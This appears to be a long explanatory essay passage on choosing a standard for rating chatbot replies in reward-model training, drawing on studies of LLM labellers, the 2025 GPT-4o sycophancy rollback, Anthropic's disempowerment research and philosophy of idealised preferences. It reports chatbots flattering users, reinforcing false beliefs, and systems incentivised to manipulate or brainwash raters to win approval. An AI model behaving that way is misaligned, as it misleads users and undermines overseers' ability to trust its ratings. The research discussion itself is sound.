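Language models now do some of the rating, and although they don't get bored or tired, their judgements also depend on the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the model judged the two labels together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same.

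Three runs of the same model on the same design typically agreed at 0.91, on a scale like the one above, but typical agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs. Much of that range reflects differences between models, but design mattered too. Showing tweets in groups of six lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points.

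Reiter and colleagues compared these results with the human labels from 2023, leaving out the designs with a confidence question because no human form had included one. The spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for the language models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. These ratios are rough because the designs were not identical.

People and models also reacted differently to the same kind of change. Asking about both labels together lowered the share that people marked as offensive by about 6 percentage points but raised it by nearly 3 for the models. A developer who has tested a form on people therefore can't assume that the results will hold for a language model. The sample contained no Claude or Gemini models. The researchers also did not train anything on the labels, so the effect on a finished reward model is untested.

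High consistency could make the problem harder to notice. When a human rater gives a reply 10 one day and 100 the next, the discrepancy shows that something is wrong. But if a language model gives the same answer every time under one design, researchers would have to change the design to see how much the model's answers depend on it.

### Giving the context to the model

A developer can keep training from blending the contexts by recording the context of each judgement and including it in the model's input. The predictor then learns A(x, c) itself. For the woman in the example, it would reproduce both columns of her ratings, whatever the value of p.

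Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether reward models can use context as an input. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which each pair of replies comes with two contexts, each favoring a different reply. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better reply is about nutrition if the essay is for a nutrition class, and about sales if it is for a business competition.

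Without the context, every model was correct about half the time, as the design guaranteed. With a short statement of what mattered, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90%, and a much smaller model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, which were meant to be easy to judge, so the figures are probably higher than they would be on real data. The contexts described the user's aims and situation. Nobody has used this method to show that a model can learn the difference between an instant rating and a considered one, though nothing suggests that this would be harder in principle.

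Some models failed to follow the context even when it was explicit. The researchers told them to rate worse replies higher, which should have reversed almost all their choices. One small Llama 3 model still picked the normally better reply in 86.5% of cases on one test. These models are old by now, but developers would need to check new ones for the same failure.

A recorded context is also never complete. If a developer records how long raters had but not what they had just read, the model will still learn a blend of the ratings they would give after reading different things. Some contexts are too long to include. In the *Z-Reward* project, the raters' guide would have taken about 300,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes its input, before counting the written instructions.

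Even if the predictor knows exactly how the woman would rate every reply in each context, the developer can still give the contexts the wrong weights. Pitis and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error, with one part for mistakes in predicting preferences within a context and another for wrong weights. In the example, the first part is zero. If the right standard is her judgement after half an hour, Y should lead by 3 points. A developer who keeps the 55% weight on immediate ratings gets a lead of only 0.25 points, and the whole error of 2.75 points comes from the weights.

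Pitis and colleagues found that a model can sometimes infer a useful context from a person's past choices. With 32 examples of a simulated user's preferences, accuracy rose from 53% to 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the user's true profile. The examples helped because they contain evidence of what the user is like. The woman's choices likewise show that she prefers X at first and Y later, and a perfect predictor would predict both. But a developer who wants to train a chatbot on those predictions still has to decide whether to use her first reaction, her later one, or a weighted combination.

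## Which real rating conditions could serve as the standard?

Developers can collect ratings only under real conditions, so it makes sense to look for a standard there first. Four conditions have serious support, and each could apply to the woman who shows a chatbot her work. She could rate the reply right after reading it. A trained rater could judge the exchange instead, following the developer's written instructions. She could say before the conversation how she wants the chatbot to treat her mistakes. Or she could rate the reply months later, after sending the work to an employer and learning the result.

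### The user at the moment of use

The user usually knows best what she wants from a conversation. For example, she may want encouragement the night before a deadline, when it is too late to fix the work, and a stranger reading the exchange could not tell. Her ratings cost little to collect, and a predictor trained on them learns from the conditions in which people use the chatbot. Using her ratings as the standard also respects her choices, since an adult who is content with a reply has not asked the developer to judge it for her.

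OpenAI gave such ratings more influence in April 2025 and soon regretted the result. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and an update to GPT-4o added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like the update, and the company's standard tests also looked good. But some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

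OpenAI sided with the users and began the launch on 24 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

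The users and experts differed in time, information and instructions as well as in who they were, and any of these could explain why they disagreed. The users talked to the model about their own concerns and could react on the spot. The experts spent a long time looking for faults, and they had absorbed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. An expert might have pressed thumbs-up if the model had just praised their own business plan, and a user might have found the model slightly off after spending an afternoon checking it against the Model Spec. To learn whether the people or the conditions made the difference, OpenAI would have had to ask each group to judge in both ways, and its account describes no such test.

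Users may not have been unanimous either. OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the launch. If that feedback helped change the company's mind, then users approved of the model in the small test and disapproved a few days later, perhaps because they had used it for longer or because the test had missed some kinds of people.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This resembles a rise in p, the share of immediate ratings in the example of the woman and her three replies. OpenAI added the thumbs ratings as a useful signal, without intending to make the model flatter people. The update also contained several other changes, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the thumbs ratings.

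Users also seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for what they call disempowerment potential, the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that the user's colleagues are conspiring against him, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends to an ex. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

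The researchers measured approval using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

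Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that those who do may not be typical. Users are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. The figures therefore show that users often like these conversations, but not whether the risky parts are the reason.

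In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The "soft" sycophantic version was instructed to be supportive and disagree very gently, and the "hard" sycophantic version to agree even when this made it less accurate. Participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales.

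The researchers separately tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The ratings in the table are statistically adjusted differences from the objective version.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
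| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants liked the objective version least, and their ratings of the baseline did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a developer relying on these ratings would have had no clear reason to reject a model that gave up almost all its correct answers under pressure.

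The participants were discussing questions on which reasonable people disagree, so they didn't necessarily prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that they did not vary agreement separately from warmth. People may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement, and might have been just as happy with an assistant that disagreed kindly. If so, they had a reasonable objection to its tone, and a developer should not dismiss their ratings as a taste for flattery.

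Agreeableness did not always do measurable harm. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Another language model scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were short and fairly easy, so better feedback may have had little room to improve them.

### A trained rater following written instructions

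A trained rater has no stake in whether someone else's work is praised. She can check facts that the user took on trust and consider people outside the conversation, such as a partner the chatbot has called toxic. A developer can also publish the rater's instructions so that outsiders can see the standard and argue with it. OpenAI gives this as one reason for making the Model Spec public.

The main weakness is that the ratings reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions. For example, the InstructGPT raters might judge a helpful but dangerous reply differently depending on whether they were rating it for training or for the final evaluation. If a rater disagrees with her instructions, her rating may not reflect her own approval at all.

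Since InstructGPT came out in 2022, developers have published much longer standards, and AI models now help apply them. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes examples generated from such standards, although human feedback is still central.

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. Claude should consider users' immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated expectations, right to make their own decisions and long-term wellbeing. It should not be sycophantic, and users may rely on it in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But if she has said that she wants to become a better programmer, doing all the work for her may not be in her interest.

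OpenAI's summary of the Model Spec instead emphasizes helping users "make their own best decisions". It says models should try to understand the user's goals, clear up uncertain details and give critical feedback, but should not steer people with an agenda.

The reply that flatters the woman and ignores her mistake would probably fail both standards. But the standards could give different results for a man who lets a chatbot plan all his meals and never thinks about food again. If he would be glad of this on reflection, his reliance passes Anthropic's test. It is less clear that he is making his own best decisions, because a rater would have to judge whether handing over the planning counts as one.

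The phrase "would endorse on reflection" also changes the rater's job, because she has to predict what the user would approve of after reflecting rather than report what she approves of herself. The passage doesn't specify how long the user reflects or what he knows. Christiano at least proposed a few hours of reflection. So a developer who chooses trained raters as the standard and then gives them this instruction is using them to estimate a different standard, the user's approval after reflection.

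Written standards also depend partly on users' reactions, since OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially as it has learned more about what users prefer. This makes the document more responsive to the people it affects, but it could also bring back some of the preferences that the trained raters were meant to correct. OpenAI has also released tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, but these can't show whether the document's priorities are right.

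One experiment suggests that a broad standard such as "helpful, honest and harmless" does little to protect users from disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw such replies from a model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the best. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little when there were more replies to choose from. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference for such replies that the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model that classified the replies sometimes judged similar ones differently, so the researchers warn that the true effect may be even smaller than they measured.

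### The person before the system has influenced her

People rate a reply after reading it, so the reply may already have changed how they judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that this is why RLHF can reward a system for flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A developer could avoid the problem by asking people what they approve of before the system influences them.

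Some AI safety researchers defend this choice by comparing it with a simpler problem. A machine that tries to maximise the output of its utility function could get the highest possible number by rewriting the function. One solution is to make the machine evaluate every plan with its current function. A plan to rewrite the function then scores badly, because it would achieve little that the current function scores highly.

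A machine that seeks a person's future approval could similarly manipulate or deceive her into approving. The matching solution is to evaluate each plan by whether she approves of it now. The machine would then reject a plan to brainwash Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's proposal, because the plan would appal him now, even though it would please him once he was brainwashed.

People sometimes behave this way. For example, someone may pride himself on honesty because a person he admires values it. He usually wouldn't fake honesty to win her respect, even if he were sure to succeed, because he imagines what she would think of the plan itself. This suggests that a capable mind can have such a motive, but it doesn't show how to build one into a machine.

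Relying on the present overseer's approval has two practical difficulties. A machine may consider millions of plans, far more than she could inspect, so it would have to use a learned prediction of her approval. That prediction is least reliable for plans unlike any she has judged before, which could include new ways of manipulating her. She may also have no useful opinion about a plan she doesn't understand, such as one that uses an unfamiliar method in chemistry.

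The method is simpler for everyday matters. Before showing the chatbot her work, the woman could say that she wants to hear about any mistakes, and flattery would not have influenced that answer. But she would be approving a general policy before seeing its results. Someone who asks for brutal honesty and then finds it discouraging has perhaps learned something about herself, and a standard that always favours her earlier answer would leave out what she learned.

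Carroll and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare earlier and later judgements. In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he believes them, he rates it at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. What the system should do depends on which Bob does the rating:

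- If Bob rates everything as he is at the start, the system should never show him the theories.
- If Bob rates each step as he is at that moment, the first showing costs 100 points and every later one gains 100. Over three or more steps, the best plan is to convert him.
- If Bob rates everything as he is at the end, one step is enough, because the converted Bob gives even the first showing +100.

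The second rule resembles a system optimised for high moment-of-use ratings over a long period. Such a system has an incentive to make Bob easier to please, even though he dislikes the first step.

The first rule gives the most attractive answer here, but only because Bob starts out sceptical. If he had already believed the theories when the developer collected his ratings, the rule would require the system to keep showing them to him, and to try to convert him again if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot that learns from a client's initial preferences and keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client might have come to question.

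Judging by the earlier self doesn't always prevent influence, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. If his present preferences set the standard, an AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every period of that life at −10.

It can also be hard to identify a time before the system's influence. If a person has used chatbots for years, they could have influenced any of her recent opinions. Carroll and colleagues consider using the preferences that she would have developed without the system. Unlike a standard fixed at the start, this allows her to change her mind, but nobody can observe what those preferences would have been. It also gives no credit for changes that the system helped to bring about, even good ones, such as a love of mathematics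 that a child learned from a tutoring program.

### The same person after living with the result

Later, the woman knows things no earlier judge could have known, such as whether the employer noticed the mistake. She has also had to live with the consequences. In the simulated shop, chatbots that learned from hindsight served customers much better than those that learned from immediate ratings.

After withdrawing a GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings of long-term satisfaction are slow to collect, and they may be biased if unhappy users leave before anyone asks them.

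The thumbs ratings give some evidence of how users judge a conversation later. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a conversation had already affected the user. When they found signs of distorted value judgements or actions, users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

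This is weaker evidence for hindsight than it seems. The researchers often recognised these cases because users expressed regret, so poor ratings from the same users are unsurprising. The study also compares different conversations and doesn't follow one person from approval to regret.

The ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because people who still hold a false belief can't object to it the way they can to a message that didn't sound like them. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief from the conversation, they still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money. Most continued to believe the theories and expressed no regret.

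The main objection to trusting the later self is that the system may have shaped the person who now approves. The disappointed television buyer could see that her screen lacked the resolution she wanted, whatever the chatbot had told her. But if a chatbot has persuaded someone that his family is spying on him, he will judge the chatbot by that belief and may be grateful for the warning.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to keep the advantages of later judgement while limiting this problem. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should control the influence instead of pretending to avoid it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing as far as it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy certain constraints. Two of them can be written roughly as follows:

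regret about the whole course of events, judged at time T ≤ ε

Σ_t (distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and under a baseline) ≤ B

The first constraint is that the later self, looking back from time T, must not strongly wish that events had taken another readily available course. The second limits how much the system may change her preferences in total, and a further rule limits how fast it may change them. Converting Bob would satisfy the first constraint, since the converted Bob has no regrets, but would break the second if B were small.

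Someone has to choose T, ε, B and the baseline. The choice of T can decide the result, because criticism may hurt on the day it is given, seem helpful a month later and be forgotten after a year. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change course. They call their constraints normative choices and don't claim that these are uniquely correct.

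The second constraint also has a technical gap because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. A system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes might leave the average unchanged and so be counted as having no influence.

Even a perfect measure of how much influence occurred would not show whether the influence was good. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence in Bob's case seem desirable. Suppose Bob hates the first weeks of a language course but loves it once he can hold a conversation. His ratings could go from −100 to +100 as before, and many people would now agree with his later rating.

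Kanwal and Tran have another constraint, which is that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. This rules out the conspiracy theories but allows the language course. But suppose a chatbot companion gradually makes someone content with fewer friends, without telling him anything false. He would have been dismayed by the change beforehand, but he approves of it afterwards. The constraint does not rule this out, so whether it is permitted depends on how much influence the developer has decided to allow.

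## Would longer and better-informed reflection give one answer?

Every real condition for rating has a weakness that could matter. The user in the moment lacks facts, her earlier self lacks experience, and the system may have shaped her later self. Many philosophers have therefore appealed to what a person would approve of if she knew everything relevant and had thought about it for long enough. Developers appeal to the same idea when they want users to endorse a chatbot's behaviour on reflection. This idealised approval can serve as the standard only if there is a definite answer to what the person would approve of.

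### Ideal observers and informed advisers

Philosophers developed these proposals as theories of what is right or good, but each one also picks out a context for judging:

- Roderick Firth (1952) described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if this observer would approve of it.
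- Richard Brandt (1979) kept the actual person and put her desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. She brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, while nobody praises, rewards or pressures her. The desires that survive are rational.
- Peter Railton (1986) turned the informed self into an adviser. A person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

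*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains why Railton's account needs an adviser. Suppose a labourer's fully informed counterpart has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to spend the day on a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. So Railton considers what the counterpart would want for the labourer, given the labourer's actual circumstances.

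The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to AI in 2004 with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Christiano later applied the idea to single actions. His approval-directed agent would choose the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection", and he said a formal version would need to define that phrase.

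These judges could disagree about how the chatbot should reply to the woman who shows it her work. Firth's observer has no pride at stake, so the flattering reply would not please him. Railton's adviser would also want her to know about the mistake, but might prefer that she hear about it after she has slept.

### The errors that reflection corrects

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. If she found out, she would say that she had been mistaken about what she wanted. The customer who bought a television without the resolution she needed would say the same. Both would recognise the error themselves, so nobody has to impose a standard on them. This is the best argument for idealising, and it explains why raters' actual approval seems too crude a target.

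Supporters usually want reflection to correct other things as well. A traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York might pay for a series of ticket swaps that ends with the original ticket, and would presumably want to stop. Someone might discover that he took up a cause to impress a friend, and then lose interest in it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is drawn to this approach but doubts that it can do all its supporters hope, points out that such cases differ from the first woman's. Information about the sweetheart is enough to correct her mistake, but no information settles which of his three preferences the traveller should give up. Similarly, a cause can be worth supporting whatever first attracted someone to it. Carlsmith suspects that people find the approach convincing because they are thinking of simple factual mistakes,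 when it would mostly have to resolve conflicts between things a person cares about.

### Learning the same facts in a different order

For purely factual beliefs, the order of the evidence should make no difference. In Bayesian reasoning, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. If one piece triples the odds and another halves them, even odds become 1.5 to 1 whichever comes first.

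A rater's final approval may depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose she starts at 5 out of 10, and each new experience moves her halfway towards the rating it supports. One experience supports a 10 and another a 0. If she has them in that order, she goes to 7.5 and then to 3.75. In the opposite order, she goes to 2.5 and then to 6.25. If she repeats the experiences many times, her starting point stops mattering, but she still ends each round at about 3.3 in the first order and 6.7 in the second. The order wouldn't matter if she gave every experience equal weight, but full information doesn't guarantee that she would.

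This is only a toy model, but people do sometimes respond to order in this way. Patients considering a low-risk treatment may be less willing to accept it if they hear about the risks after the benefits rather than before. The order made no difference for the high-risk treatments tested.

More troublingly, an early experience may change how someone judges everything after it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might call it brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth. "Full information" seems to require that he read it, but more information doesn't settle whether he should read it before or after the books that might have kept him an altruist.

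The best reply is that the order of the evidence affects real people because they forget things and get tired, and that an ideal judge would do neither. She could review all the evidence at once, notice that the last item had influenced her too much and correct for it. This seems right for influences she regards as mistakes, but people don't regard all such influences that way. Someone who loves her home town knows that she would have loved another if she had grown up there, and usually sees no reason to correct her affection.

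### Philosophers who were told to reflect

If training and reflection make people's judgements depend less on wording and order, professional philosophers should show this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields.

Participants first rated how bad it was to save five people from a runaway boxcar in a way that killed one other person. In the Switch dilemma, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. Participants compared this with either Push, where someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, where someone drops a person there through a trapdoor. They then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about deaths.

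The researchers asked a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before seeing each question, and could then take as long as they liked.

| Judgement | Under one version | Under the other |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 79% when the options described deaths | 32% when they described lives saved |
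| Other academics choosing the risky programme | 83% when the options described deaths | 43% when they described lives saved |
| All participants rating Push and Switch as equally bad | 45% when Push came first | 24% when Switch came first |
| All participants rating Drop and Switch as equally bad | 70% when Drop came first | 46% when Switch came first |

The philosophers were no less susceptible to wording or order than the other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, did no better than the rest.

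People told to reflect took about twice as long (a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, against 49), and fewer of them rated their two dilemmas as equally bad (39%, against 54% of the others). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instruction reduced the effects of wording or order, although the study was large enough to detect even a fairly small reduction.

A minute and a half is still far from ideal reflection, and participants rated the first dilemma before they saw the second. Someone who rated Switch leniently might have revised her rating after reading Push. This matters because Horne and Livengood thought there was only weak evidence that people who have seen all the same cases end up with different views.

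After everyone had seen both dilemmas, the researchers also asked whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. In their earlier study, from 2012, 62% of philosophers said it was worse when Switch had come first, and 46% when it had come second. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, which are not significantly different. Order clearly affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but it is uncertain whether it affects the principles they hold afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from both effects, though they have found no evidence that it does.

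### Knowing two lives from the inside

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with people who must choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would lead them to value different things. A fully informed judge would have to know what each life is like for the person living it, as well as the facts about the options.

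Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered how one judge could acquire that knowledge. A judge who lived the lives one after another and remembered them all could not experience the later ones as someone new to them would. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like in one of the later lives.

Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Each experience would then be fresh, but she would still need a point of view from which to compare them, and each life would have given her a different one. If she had loved both a religious life and a secular one, she might rank each above the other when judging from the point of view it gave her.

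Rosati doubts that any neutral point of view is available. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change her personality so completely that she would have none of her own left on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her.

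Shemmer accepts that this argument defeats the standard version of the theory. But several people have defended weaker versions:

- Norlin replies that Rosati has shown the ideal adviser to be hard to imagine, which falls short of showing that she is impossible. He suggests that we require the person to know only what she is capable of knowing.
- Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person who lives it.
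- Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, as people do in ordinary life.

The last two replies appear in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, who thinks Sobel's argument depends on the judge never making a mistake. If the judge may sometimes be wrong, she does not need full information either.

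These answers are convincing for most ratings of chatbot replies. The woman doesn't have to live several lives to find out whether a correction is sound and how it feels to receive one. The answers are less convincing when a system could change what someone values, as with the companion chatbot that gradually makes a man content with fewer friends. To compare the two lives, he would have to know both kinds of contentment. Norlin's weaker requirement also leaves open how much the man is capable of knowing, which depends on whether he has an afternoon or ten years to learn.

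### Why should a hypothetical reaction count?

Suppose an ideal judge is possible and gives a clear verdict. David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why her reaction should have more authority than the actual person's. He compared the judge to a watch. We have reason to charge a watch's battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make it wrong, and we would not have that reason to charge it.

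Enoch thinks this leaves idealisers with a dilemma. If some things are good whatever anyone desires, informed desires may be a better guide to what is good than actual desires, but they don't make it good. If desires make things good, there is no independent truth about what is good that informed desires could match more closely, and no obvious reason to prefer them to the desires people actually have. Choosing informed desires because they give more acceptable results looks like adjusting the theory to fit answers reached on other grounds.

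Sobel, who attacked full-information accounts in 1994, later defended idealisation against this objection. He argues that a desire based on a false picture of a thing is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart wanted the marriage she imagined. Information improves her desire by connecting it to the real marriage, and we can say this without assuming that any particular marriage would be good for her.

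His analogy is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. They want her to react to the flavours themselves, and they need no prior view about which should win.

Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's reply seems strong for the kind of case he describes, and gives a developer a principled reason to tell the rater about the mistake in her work. She gave the flattering reply an 8 because she thought its praise was accurate, so she was rating an accurate reply, which she had not received.

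Sobel's argument gives less support to other parts of the usual ideal, such as calmness. After half an hour, the woman may have calmed down without learning anything new about the reply. If we trust her calm judgement more, it is because we think people judge better when calm. Sobel's argument doesn't show that, since the woman could have an accurate picture of the reply before or after calming down.

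Besides being calm, Railton's adviser must care about the person he is advising, and Shemmer observes that being informed doesn't ensure this. The adviser might undergo a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and then want the person he is advising to convert too. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to explain what is good for someone.

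Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't apply to theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of analysing it. A developer could do the same and openly adopt informed approval as the target because it serves users well. That position is coherent, but the developer would have to defend the choice of target, and the ideal of informed approval can't provide that defence by itself.

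### Who chooses the procedure?

Reflection can take many forms. A person might think alone for a week, argue with friends for a year, or consult a parliament of her own copies that debates for a thousand years. Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the correct one and finds a problem with each.

We could look for a procedure for reflection that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Reflecting with full information is the most promising candidate, but it doesn't settle how much weight she should give a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. Scientists can check which ways of reasoning lead to true predictions, but if an answer is supposed to be correct because the procedure produced it, we have no separate answer to check the procedure against.

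We may not be able to rely on the person's own preference to choose the procedure. She may have no preference, or one that changes with her mood and what she has just read. She may also be mistaken, for example if she prefers a procedure that fixes her beliefs early and never exposes her to the facts that would change them.

The remaining option is the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because we need to know what ideal reflection is before we can find out what she would choose. Her approval of a procedure afterwards is not enough either, because a machine that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

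Christiano has a practical answer to part of this question. He argues that judging an entire future might take extreme reflection, but judging an AI system's next action takes much less. Suppose the system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To judge which box is the better bet, the overseer needs only the evidence the system has and at least as much thought as the system gives it. She doesn't need to know where the diamond is. People could actually do this kind of reflection with help from AI assistants, and developers could train on the results.

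This makes "upon reflection" much less hypothetical. It works best when the hard part of the decision is factual. A rater could have all the information a chatbot has about the woman's work and still have to decide how much her comfort matters compared with the correction. AI assistants also add a new influence on the rater, since somebody has to choose which arguments they present and in what order.

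Another reply is that some vagueness is harmless. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Carlsmith accepts that the more plausible forms of reflection might agree on a lot, even if they differ on details. He doubts, for example, that any of them would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks.

### A weekend of briefing and discussion

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers have given ordinary people more information and time than they usually get. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method for this, the deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and asks experts questions. The participants then answer the questionnaire again.

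In September 2019, Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend of this kind, called America in One Room. Before the event, 79% of the Republicans agreed that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. On most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. A control group answered the same questions without attending, which makes it unlikely that the news or repeated questioning caused the changes.

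These shifts are about as large as the framing effects in the philosophers' study, and many people would trust the later answers more. But other forms of discussion can push people in the opposite direction. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups more conservative, so residents of the two cities ended up further apart. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

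Fishkin replies that deliberative polls prevent polarisation by mixing people with different views and giving them moderators and balanced material. The results from Dallas support him. But this also means that the effect of discussion depends on who takes part and what they read. A conservative from Colorado Springs might move left after a weekend in Dallas and right after an afternoon with her neighbours. Most of us would prefer the weekend because we think people should hear from those who disagree with them, which is a good reason based on a view about how people ought to deliberate.

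### What agreement between procedures would show

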